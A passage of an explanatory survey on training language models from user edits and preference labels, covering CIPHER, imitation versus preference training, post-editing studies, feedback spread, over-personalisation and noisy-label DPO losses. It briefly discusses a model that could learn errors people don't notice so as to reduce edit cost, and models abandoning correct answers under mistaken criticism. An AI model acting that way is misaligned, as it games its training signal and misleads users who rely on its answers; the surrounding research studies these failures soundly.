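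6. CIPHER stores the result with the task.

The threshold is there because a language model asked to explain a tiny edit would conclude that the user has no preference, when in fact the draft already suited them.

Descriptions could filter out some incidental changes, since a model that compares the two versions of the email above would probably write "formal and brief" and leave out the typo. The user can also read a description and correct it. Because CIPHER looks for similar tasks, a formal greeting for Dr Lee doesn't have to affect emails to the user's sister.

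Gao and colleagues tested the method on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The user had different preferences for different kinds of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a second-person narrative for Reddit posts. The assistant wasn't told which kind of document it had.

| Method | Total edit cost, summaries | Total edit cost, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
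| One description for all tasks, based on early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Similar past edits as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Access to the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the amount of editing needed by almost a third for summaries and by two thirds for emails, or by 73% for emails with a different measure of how similar two tasks are. Using the same description for every task made the summaries worse than learning nothing, probably because the assistant consistently used a style that was wrong for most documents.

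The descriptions were often imperfect. For summaries, they were closest to the preference for the right kind of document in 48% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. Near the end of one run, the description for film reviews was "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". The simulated user wanted concise questions and answers, but whimsy wasn't among its preferences for film reviews. This is unintended learning, but a user could spot and delete it.

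The simulated user was also designed not to edit drafts that already satisfied the preference, though real editors make such unnecessary edits. When simply asked to edit a draft, GPT-4 always changed something, so the researchers had it first check whether the draft satisfied the preference and edit only if it didn't.

In a small test, the researchers gave three people the preference and asked them to edit drafts only where they didn't follow it. The participants left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, and 77% of those by an assistant that knew the preference. In the other 23%, either the assistant had followed the preference badly or the participants changed things the preference didn't cover.

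### The balance assumption

Misra and colleagues wanted to know which of the three readings works best for which users. To prove anything, they needed a model of how people edit, and they assumed the following balance:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

The left side compares how often users would change draft y into y′ with how often they would change y′ into y. On the right, π\* is the ideal model, the one that best balances a low expected edit cost against staying near the starting point. If the ideal model would write "Dear Dr Lee" four times as often as "Hi Sam", then users must change "Hi Sam" to "Dear Dr Lee" four times as often as the reverse.

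Under this assumption, as in the Boltzmann model, mistakes are possible but bad ones are rare. Misra and colleagues use this assumption to show that the preference formula suits edits, although its inventors designed it for people comparing two model outputs.

Incidental changes fit the assumption badly. Suppose a user accidentally turns "Tuesday" into "Teusday" 1% of the time and corrects "Teusday" 90% of the time. The balance implies that the ideal model misspells the word once for every 90 times it spells it correctly. Similarly, if an editor habitually replaces "utilise" and almost never puts it back, the balance implies that the ideal model almost never writes "utilise", even if the editor would have been happy with it.

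Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has a probability of at least γ of turning any draft into the best possible response. They prove that one round of editing then closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the drafts and the ideal model's output. At most 20% of the gap remains after editing if γ is 0.8, but up to 90% may remain if γ is 0.1. A user who leaves every acceptable draft alone could have a γ close to zero.

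This leads to different predictions for the three methods:

- Imitation reproduces the edited texts, so it can keep whatever gap the editing left, however many examples it has. It should do well with thorough editors.
- Preference training has no such limit, because each edit only has to point in the right direction. It needs more data if the examples don't cover the kinds of text that the model might write.
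- The cost method does best when edit cost is easy to predict and the starting model already writes good responses some of the time. Its guarantee doesn't need the balance assumption.

These are upper bounds on error and on the data each method needs, so they suggest which method to try without guaranteeing a winner.

The definition of the ideal model gives credit to drafts that users leave alone, including drafts with errors that they overlook. The translation students who worked from a more idiomatic draft seemed to leave more of its errors in place, so a model trained to minimise edit cost could learn to make errors that people don't notice.

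### Thorough and partial editors

The experiments tested imitation and preference training but not the cost method, which Misra and colleagues considered too hard to implement. They reused the tasks from Gao and colleagues. One language model wrote the drafts, and another played two kinds of user. The thorough user edited each draft to satisfy every preference on its list for that kind of document, while the partial user edited for only some of them, chosen at random. The same perfect draft would have satisfied both users.

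The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user, and trained a separate model on each set. They then measured edit cost per word of the draft on 200 new tasks, always with the thorough user as editor.

| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
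| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, the imitation results match the theory. Imitating thorough editors nearly halved the edit cost. Imitating partial editors barely reduced it, though this result varied a lot across the three runs. Preference training did worse than no training when the editors were thorough, but better than imitation when they were partial.

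The email results don't fully fit this account, because preference training beat imitation with both kinds of editor. For summaries, the advantage of preference training with partial editors also disappeared when a different language model played the user in the final test. The edit costs were then 0.78 with preference training and 0.77 with imitation.

Part of the poor result for preference training may have little to do with how people edit. The models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before measuring edit cost, but a model that repeats itself like this may have other faults.

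Training on both objectives gave by far the best summaries, but it didn't help with emails from partial editors. The last row of the table shows a more cautious approach, in which the system keeps several trained models and learns which to use from the edit costs of its new drafts. It mostly picks the model with the lowest average edit cost so far, but occasionally tries those it has used less. Its worst shortfall against the best method in any column was 0.16, about the same as for training on both objectives, compared with 0.58 for imitation alone and 0.87 for preference training alone.

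All the editors in these experiments were language models working from short lists of preferences that the researchers had written. The partial user is a reasonable imitation of someone who fixes only some of a draft's faults, so the results are informative about incomplete edits. They are much less informative about incidental edits, because the models weren't short of time and had no lifelong dislike of words such as "utilise".

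*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on people's corrections to machine translations from English into German and Russian. The training used a version of preference training that aims for a fixed gap between the edited text and the draft instead of widening the gap indefinitely. An automatic judge scored the model's translations out of 100.

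| Text | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| People's edited translations | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| Model before training | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Model after imitation | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Model after preference training | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Model after imitation, then preference training | 97.5 | 94.4 |

Preference training alone did badly in Russian, where the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text. Making the edited version more probable relative to the draft doesn't help much if the model is unlikely to write either. Editors had also left 57% of the Russian drafts unchanged, compared with 6% of the German ones, so there were fewer pairs to learn from.

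Imitation followed by preference training scored slightly higher than the human editors. This supports combining the two readings, but a score for the whole translation doesn't show whether the model learned only what the editors intended or also picked up their habits.

### How many edits are unnecessary

Studies of machine translation give the best available figures on how often people change text that was already correct. Koponen and Salmi found a figure of 34% among students. They also cite earlier work in which de Almeida classed 16% to 25% of changes as preferential, meaning that the translation was accurate and grammatical without them.

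Koponen and colleagues extended the student experiment to 33 people and compared drafts from three types of translation system. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), Minder, Mestivier and Kübler asked translators and language-technology researchers to edit French translations of scientific abstracts to the standard of a French journal, and encouraged the researchers to edit abstracts of their own papers.

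| Editors and drafts | Share of edits to text that was already correct |
|---|---|
| Students, statistical system | 29% |
| Students, neural system | 37% |
| Students, rule-based system | 64% |
| Translators, scientific abstracts | 25% |
| Researchers, scientific abstracts | 32% |

An unnecessary edit can still be intended. In Koponen and Salmi's pilot study, the drafts sometimes translated "output" as "production" in one sentence and as "publication" in another. If both were acceptable, the raters counted a change made for consistency as unnecessary, although the student presumably made it on purpose. Koponen and colleagues link much of the high figure for the rule-based system to the second-person forms and subject pronouns in its Finnish. When many editors independently delete the same kind of pronoun, they probably share a preference that a translation system should learn.

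Editors who make many unnecessary changes can still be careful. In the study of abstracts, the researchers changed correct text more often than the translators did, but they also fixed more errors, leaving 19% uncorrected compared with the translators' 37%. On a 100-point scale, the researchers raised the average quality of the drafts from 62 to 87, while the translators raised it to 78. A learner that gave less weight to people who made many optional changes would have discounted the better editors.

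Edits that introduce errors are more likely to be incidental. Among the students, 5% to 6% of edits were incorrect. This is only a rough estimate of how many were slips, because people can deliberately choose a wrong word that they believe is right. Classifying edits also involves judgement. Pairs of raters agreed 95% of the time on whether an edit was correct and 90% on whether it was necessary.

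### When editors disagree

People who edit the same text often disagree about whether it needs editing. In Koponen's experiment with 139 sentences, all participants accepted a machine translation unedited for 59 sentences, and all of them edited one for 6. Participants were split on the other 74. For one sentence, 3 of the 11 participants passed over a correct translation and corrected one with several errors, apparently because they preferred its verb for "want".

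Professional writers also edit the same text differently. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. All three objected to a comparison of some numbers to an unsolvable riddle. Two called it a cliché and replaced it with different wordings, while the third called it unnecessary and deleted it. Their edits are fairly strong evidence that the comparison was unwelcome, but much weaker evidence of what, if anything, should replace it.

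Edits also depend on how the software presents the draft. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators edit Italian or Dutch translations of the same English texts. Some worked with plain text, and others saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. The Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them, and their edits shifted towards the highlighted words.

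Each condition had only three translators per language, so personal differences could explain part of this, although the researchers balanced the groups for speed. Translators who saw highlights did correct more of the serious errors that the researchers had planted, but most said the highlights had not influenced their choices. If they were wrong about that, asking people which of their edits they intended may give unreliable answers, and a learner should at least record what was on the screen when people edited.

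### Labels for the reasons behind edits

A learner's task would be easier if editors gave a reason for each change. In the main study of *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, 18 writers edited 1,057 paragraphs written by three language models. For every edit, they selected a stretch of text, rewrote or deleted it, and chose one of the seven categories.

| Reason for the edit | Share of 8,035 edits |
|---|---|
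| Awkward word choice or phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of detail or inconsistent tense | 17% |

About 74% of the edits replaced text, 18% mainly deleted it and 8% mainly added to it, with similar shares for all three models. Using an automatic measure of similarity, the researchers estimated that 70% of the edits that weren't deletions preserved the meaning. They acknowledge that the cutoff was fairly arbitrary, because edits range continuously from small rewordings to new content.

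These labels identify what the writer disliked in the original, but not which changes in the edit were meant to fix it. A writer who replaces a cliché may also shorten the sentence and alter its rhythm, and the label "cliché" is applied to the whole edit. A learner could try to use the label as a robot uses a spoken remark, trusting the changes the label explains and discounting the others. The learner would also have to allow for disagreement over the labels, since two writers can object to the same phrase for different reasons.

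The labels may also help distinguish edits that reflect the draft's quality from those that reflect the editor's taste. Paragraphs that writers rated 2 out of 10 received an average of 10.2 edits, and those they rated 10 received 2.4. Edits for clichés and awkward wording became rarer as ratings rose, but edits for unnecessary exposition and lack of detail stayed about as common. Writers may therefore cut exposition and add detail even in prose they rate highly.

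## When language models learn too much from a correction

Suppose a user cuts a rambling email to half its length and tells the model to keep it short. The user intended every part of this correction, but the model can still over-update by writing shorter essays and recipes too. Language models may also over-update by giving up a right answer because a user wrongly objects to it or, when trained on many people's preferences, by learning from answers that people gave by mistake.

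### Feedback that spreads too far

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, measured how far a correction spreads, using 100 pieces of feedback that applied only in some situations. One asked the model to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. They gave each training method two scores:

- *Adherence* is how much better the new answers follow the feedback than the original model's did, on requests where it applies. It runs from −1 to 1.
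- *Spread* is the average size of the same difference, in either direction, on requests where the feedback doesn't apply. It should be close to 0.

The simplest method is to put the feedback in the model's instructions and tell the model to use it only where relevant. This gave good adherence (0.68) but a spread of 0.50. Asking the model to first reason about the feedback's relevance halved the spread but lowered adherence to 0.40.

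Their own method, C3PO, trains the model on examples of where the feedback stops:

1. GPT-4 lists the kinds of request the feedback might apply to and writes prompts of each kind.
2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, which look related but should not be affected. For the Python feedback, one asks which C++ libraries are good for trees. An existing dataset supplies unrelated prompts, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
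3. The original model answers all the prompts. Where the feedback applies, it then revises its answer to follow the feedback.
4. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

loss = preference loss (revised answer over original) + λ₁ · imitation loss (unrelated prompts) + λ₂ · imitation loss (near misses)

The imitation losses teach the model to keep giving its original answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly.

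| Method | Adherence | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the instructions | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference training alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO removes most of the spread that comes from putting feedback in the instructions, but its adherence is 0.11 lower. Putting feedback in the instructions would be better only for a user who cared more than three times as much about adherence as about spread. Some of the remaining spread may be harmless, because the score counts differences in either direction and two answers from the same model also differ.

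The test was easier than many real corrections because the feedback tended to specify where it applied. A user who writes "Make this email shorter" might want all emails shorter or just this one. C3PO would leave that choice to GPT-4, which would choose the scope most people would. If the user wanted shorter essays too, the near misses would train the model not to write them. The method therefore protects against over-updating partly by assuming that a preference applies only where most people would expect it to.

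### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

An assistant can also store a user's preferences in memory and consult them before each answer, but it then has to decide whether each preference applies. Someone who likes jokes in messages to friends probably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax office.

*BenchPreS* (2026) tests this with formal messages. Models that more often applied preferences where they belonged also applied them more often where they didn't. The models therefore differed in how readily they applied preferences, but hardly at all in how well they selected the ones that belonged. Similarly, a robot with a single β for everything can discount a tilt only by also discounting the drop that came with it. Reasoning and prompts to be selective changed how often the models applied preferences but did not solve the problem.

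To find where the failure occurs, *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) gives a model several preferences and marks each as one to apply or one to suppress. The model states its own choice for each preference and also writes a response. Comparing the two can show whether the model chose badly or chose well and then ignored its choice. The paper concludes that the failure is in the choice.

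*OP-Bench* (2026) suggests a mechanism. While writing, models gave much more attention to remembered facts than to the user's request, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Attention here means the internal weights that control how much each earlier word influences the next one. These weights are only a rough guide to what caused a response, but the result fits the other finding that even memories related to the topic mislead models. Retrieving only related memories would therefore not be enough.

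Personalisation can also narrow an answer. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested left out more of the useful items when it had a user's profile or past conversations. A user who once asked for cheap restaurants may never hear about an expensive one they would have loved, and they can't correct the omission because they don't know about it.

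These results depend on someone judging whether a preference belonged in a response, and models are poor judges of this. *PersEvalBench* (2026) has 403 scenarios, each with one good response and one faulty one. When a response used too little of what the model knew about the user, the five AI judges said it used too much in 26.6% of cases. Pointing out the relevant part of the user's history helped only slightly. Developers who rely on such judges could suppress preferences that their models already neglect. GPT-4 also did most of the scoring for Stephan and colleagues, but its task was easier because it only had to compare two answers against a stated piece of feedback.

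A test based on the norms of formal writing can again fail users with unusual preferences. It counts a joke in a message to the tax office as an error, though the user may want one. An assistant could ask before suppressing the preference, or follow an explicit request even when it breaks the norm.

### Giving up a right answer

When a user says that an answer is wrong, the model has to weigh the objection against its own confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared how models do this with the ideal way. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how often that model was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. The researchers invented the other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or say nothing.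 They also either showed the model its first answer or hid it. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions.

Bayes' rule gives the ideal response. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%, so the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if its initial confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched far too readily when its first answer was hidden.

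| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching is right | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on two-choice questions is guessing, so the first row shows the model giving up fairly confident answers in response to advice that carries no information. On average, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after contrary advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. They add that simple flattery would make the model overreact to both kinds of advice, which is not what they found.

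In an ordinary conversation, though, a model can see its earlier answers. Contrary advice changed Gemma's answer 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence by about 20 percentage points even when it learned nothing new. The two errors roughly cancelled out, and after contrary advice the model was slightly overconfident in a visible answer. The experiment therefore shows that models weigh criticism badly, but not that they generally yield too much in conversation.

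GPT-4o also overreacted to contrary advice and stuck with visible answers. OpenAI's o1-preview stuck with visible answers too, but the researchers could not read its confidence. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Users' objections also differ from this advice because they seldom come with a stated accuracy.

### Valid and mistaken objections

A model should still yield to some corrections. Suppose it gets 75 out of 100 two-choice questions right. A careful user objects to 20 of its 25 wrong answers and 5 of its 75 right ones. A careless user objects to 15 of the wrong answers and 30 of the right ones.

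| What the model does | Right answers after a careful user's objections | After a careless user's |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 75 | 75 |
| Always yields | 90 | 60 |
| Yields only to valid objections | 95 | 90 |

On a test that includes only mistaken objections, a model that never yields would get the top score. A fair test must measure both the share of valid objections the model accepts and the share of mistaken ones it resists.

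Kumaran and colleagues came close to this in a smaller experiment, where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly. In some runs, the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one and presented that as its own. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when that answer was wrong and 8.8% when it was right. The model could evidently distinguish wrong answers from right ones when it was able to check them, but it still kept about a quarter of the planted errors.

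Gemma no longer favoured visible answers when the researchers said that the displayed answer came from a different model. It then switched 33% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31%). A system could therefore present the disputed answer as someone else's and ask for a fresh judgement. This would not stop the model from overreacting to the objection itself. To avoid that, the model would have to compare its confidence with the user's reliability, which it usually has to guess. Overestimating that reliability causes the same overconfidence as setting β too high for a robot.

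A model should resist a user's objection only when the dispute is about a fact. It can check the calendar if a user says that the meeting is on Tuesday, but a user who says that an email sounds cold is the authority on how they want to sound. A model trained to resist objections in general might defend its own taste against the user's. This would happen most to people with unusual tastes, because they would object most often.

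### Two losses for reversed labels

When companies train models on people's comparisons of two responses, some of the labels are reversed, meaning that the person preferred one response but marked the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the version of preference training given earlier for edited emails, treats every label as correct. If m is the margin by which training has come to favour the labelled response, and σ(m) is the model's probability that the label is right, the loss is:

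ℓ(m) = −log σ(m)

Each pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(m), so a label the model gives a 10% probability has nine times the effect of one it gives 90%. *ROPO* (2024) points out that this is risky because the labels a model gives the lowest probability include many of the wrong ones.

There are two simple ways to allow for a share ε of reversed labels, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare them. The *conservative* loss mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label:

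(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m)

Chowdhury and colleagues show that this loss is biased and propose a *corrected* one, which subtracts the opposite loss and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, these become 0.8 · ℓ(m) + 0.2 · ℓ(−m) and 1.33 · ℓ(m) − 0.33 · ℓ(−m). Suppose the model is 90% sure that the better of two emails is better.

| Label | DPO | Conservative | Corrected |
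|---|---|---|---|
| Right (80% of the time) | 0.105 | 0.545 | −0.627 |
| Reversed (20%) | 2.303 | 1.863 | 3.035 |
| Average | 0.545 | 0.808 | 0.105 |

The corrected loss averages 0.105, exactly what DPO would give if every label were right. But it pulls harder than DPO on each pair, including the reversed ones, so it relies on the correct labels outnumbering the reversed ones. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

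### When ε is wrong

Nobody knows the true ε of a real dataset. To see the effect of a wrong guess, suppose many people compare the same two emails, 90% of them really prefer the formal one, and a fifth of their labels get reversed. The formal email then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels. A model trained on these labels until its loss stops falling predicts the following probability that a person prefers the formal email:

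| Assumed ε | Conservative | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 74% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 80% |
| 0.2 (the true value) | 64% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 60% | Rises towards 100% |

The conservative loss moves the model away from the truth even when ε is right, but the model always ranks the formal email higher. The corrected loss recovers the truth if ε is right and helps somewhat if ε is too low. If ε is too high, the corrected loss keeps falling as the model grows more certain, so training pushes the model toward complete certainty.

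Experiments support much of this. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels reversed. On a scale where 1 is fully positive, its reviews scored 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with the conservative loss and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which matched training on clean labels. The conservative loss did beat ordinary training when they trained a separate reward model first and then used it to train the review model. In that setup, the reviews scored 0.78 with ordinary training, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the corrected loss.

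*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) tested both losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 20,000 pairs, giving each loss the true ε. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each resulting model to one trained by DPO on the original labels.

| Labels reversed | DPO | Conservative | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 44% | 49% |
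| 20% | 42% | 37% | 47% |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 40% |

The corrected loss undid only part of the damage from the reversed labels, even though its ε was correct. In theory, it gives the right answer with unlimited data, but this model had a limited number of labels, presumably one for most pairs.

Luo and colleagues also show that overestimating the share of reversed labels can increase the error in the learned weights. In a simulation with no reversed labels, that error was 0.16 with DPO and 0.45 with a corrected loss that assumed some labels were reversed. A wrong estimate can do less damage under other training methods. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects the scores of single responses for noise instead of comparing pairs, and proves that errors in its estimated flip rates only rescale one factor in the update.

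### How many labels are wrong

Developers could choose ε better if they knew how many labels people get wrong. Much of the evidence comes from a dataset of conversations that Anthropic released to train helpful and harmless assistants. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) estimates that about 25% of that dataset's labels are wrong. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on all the human labels contradicted 25% of them, and a similar model contradicted 20% of the labels in a dataset of summaries.

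Both figures count labels to which a trained model assigns low probability, so they don't independently confirm each other. Such a label may not be a mistake. If three quarters of people preferred the better response in every pair, a perfect reward model would contradict 25% of the labels even though nobody had made an error.

The estimate from Fujisawa and colleagues also depends on a setting, γ, which controls how strongly their method ignores unlikely labels. When they reversed 40% of the labels in a set of film reviews, the method estimated 24% with the γ they used throughout and 44% with a higher one. But it found the reversed labels almost perfectly in a cleaned version of the Anthropic conversations. They also inspected the labels it rejected in the original dataset and found that many came from harmful requests to which both responses gave information. A person choosing between two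 bad responses may label them inconsistently without making a slip.

A third clue comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, who tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 on the same conversations and found that 0.1 worked best. If a quarter of the labels were reversed at random, a value near 0.25 should have done better. Either fewer labels are wrong than the other estimates suggest, or the errors are not random.

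People often contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares each person's scores for responses to similar prompts. In one dataset, PRISM, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of such pairs. In another, PluriHarms, they differed that much on about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since the prompts were similar but not identical. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that annotators' judgements shift with their state while they work. Such errors would be biased in one direction for a time, and neither loss could correct them with a single ε.

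### Disagreement that isn't error

Annotators also disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), AI models labelled responses as safe or unsafe, and any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples. Earlier studies cited in the paper found more disagreement among people. Annotators may disagree because one misread a response, because the guidelines are vague, or because they have different views of what is safe.

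*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes. Researchers can usually reduce this noise by improving the task. When the task is meant to draw on people's own beliefs and experience, disagreement is signal, and researchers should record it because there is no single right label to recover.

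Sometimes an error can be found from the labels alone. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes data in which annotators choose between two responses and also grade each one. Someone who grades the chosen response "normal" and the rejected one "good" has contradicted themselves. If one person grades the pair "good" and "normal" and another grades it "good" and "bad", they agree about the order and differ only about how poor the rejected response is. Grades therefore make it possible to check for slips without relying on what most people prefer. This check can't catch someone who misread both responses, though, because their grades and their choice would be consistent.

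The losses with a single ε have no such check. Suppose nobody in the example of the two emails made a mistake, and 26% of people really prefer the casual version. The labels would be the same, and the corrected loss with ε = 0.2 would still turn a 74% majority into a 90% one. The conservative loss would reduce the majority to 64%, which is also inaccurate but doesn't shrink the minority.

### Finding the wrong labels one by one

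Newer methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates ε, the probability that a label is wrong, separately for each pair. The estimate uses the length of the responses, their probability under the model, and how clearly the model prefers one. If it is above 0.5, training reverses the label. *PLC-DPO* (2026) sorts pairs into correct, reversed and tied. The method from Fujisawa and colleagues multiplies the influence of a wrong label by the model's probability for that label, raised to the power γ. With γ = 2, a label with a 10% probability keeps 1% of its influence.

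Luo and colleagues give each pair a weight w:

P(label) = w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · (1 − σ(m))

A weight w of 1 leaves the label as it is, 0.5 removes its influence and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. This method and *PLC-DPO* both did far better than the losses with a single ε. With 30% of labels reversed, the judge preferred this method's model to one trained on the original labels 55% of the time, and preferred *PLC-DPO*'s model 54% of the time.

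They probably did not do so by finding the wrong labels. Both also beat DPO when the researchers had reversed no labels, by 53% and 54%. *PLC-DPO* applied its corrections to right and reversed labels at the same rate. The method from Luo and colleagues was more selective, but it caught only about 30% of the reversed labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged were right, rising to about three quarters when 10% of labels were reversed. Some of the original labels may have been wrong already, but part of the benefit probably came from restraining the model in general.

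Luo and colleagues prove that no method can reliably tell from one label whether it has been reversed, even if the learner knows exactly how strong the true preference is. If 73% of people prefer one email, and a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the learner's best guess is wrong 27% of the time. The guess improves only when nearly everyone agrees, which is also when a deliberate but unusual choice looks most like a mistake.

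All of these methods treat conflict with the model's predictions as a sign of error, so they can mistake an unusual taste, such as liking long, ornate emails, for an error. The reliability scores for individual annotators have the same problem. Removing or reversing suspect labels tends to improve scores. In *RLTHF*, training on the Anthropic conversations after reversing the contradicted labels raised the model's win rate over its starting point from 51% to 56%. But if the judge shares the majority's taste, its scores would rise whether the reversals had removed mistakes or minority preferences.

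Collecting more answers from each person would help here too, because someone who likes ornate emails will choose them again, while an accidental click is unlikely to recur. A learner could then keep the unusual preference for that person without applying it to everyone else. Unintended habits would also recur, though, and could still be mistaken for preferences.

Even if a method found every reversed label, the model could still learn a typo from an edited email. The edited version is better than the draft despite the typo, so its label is correct.
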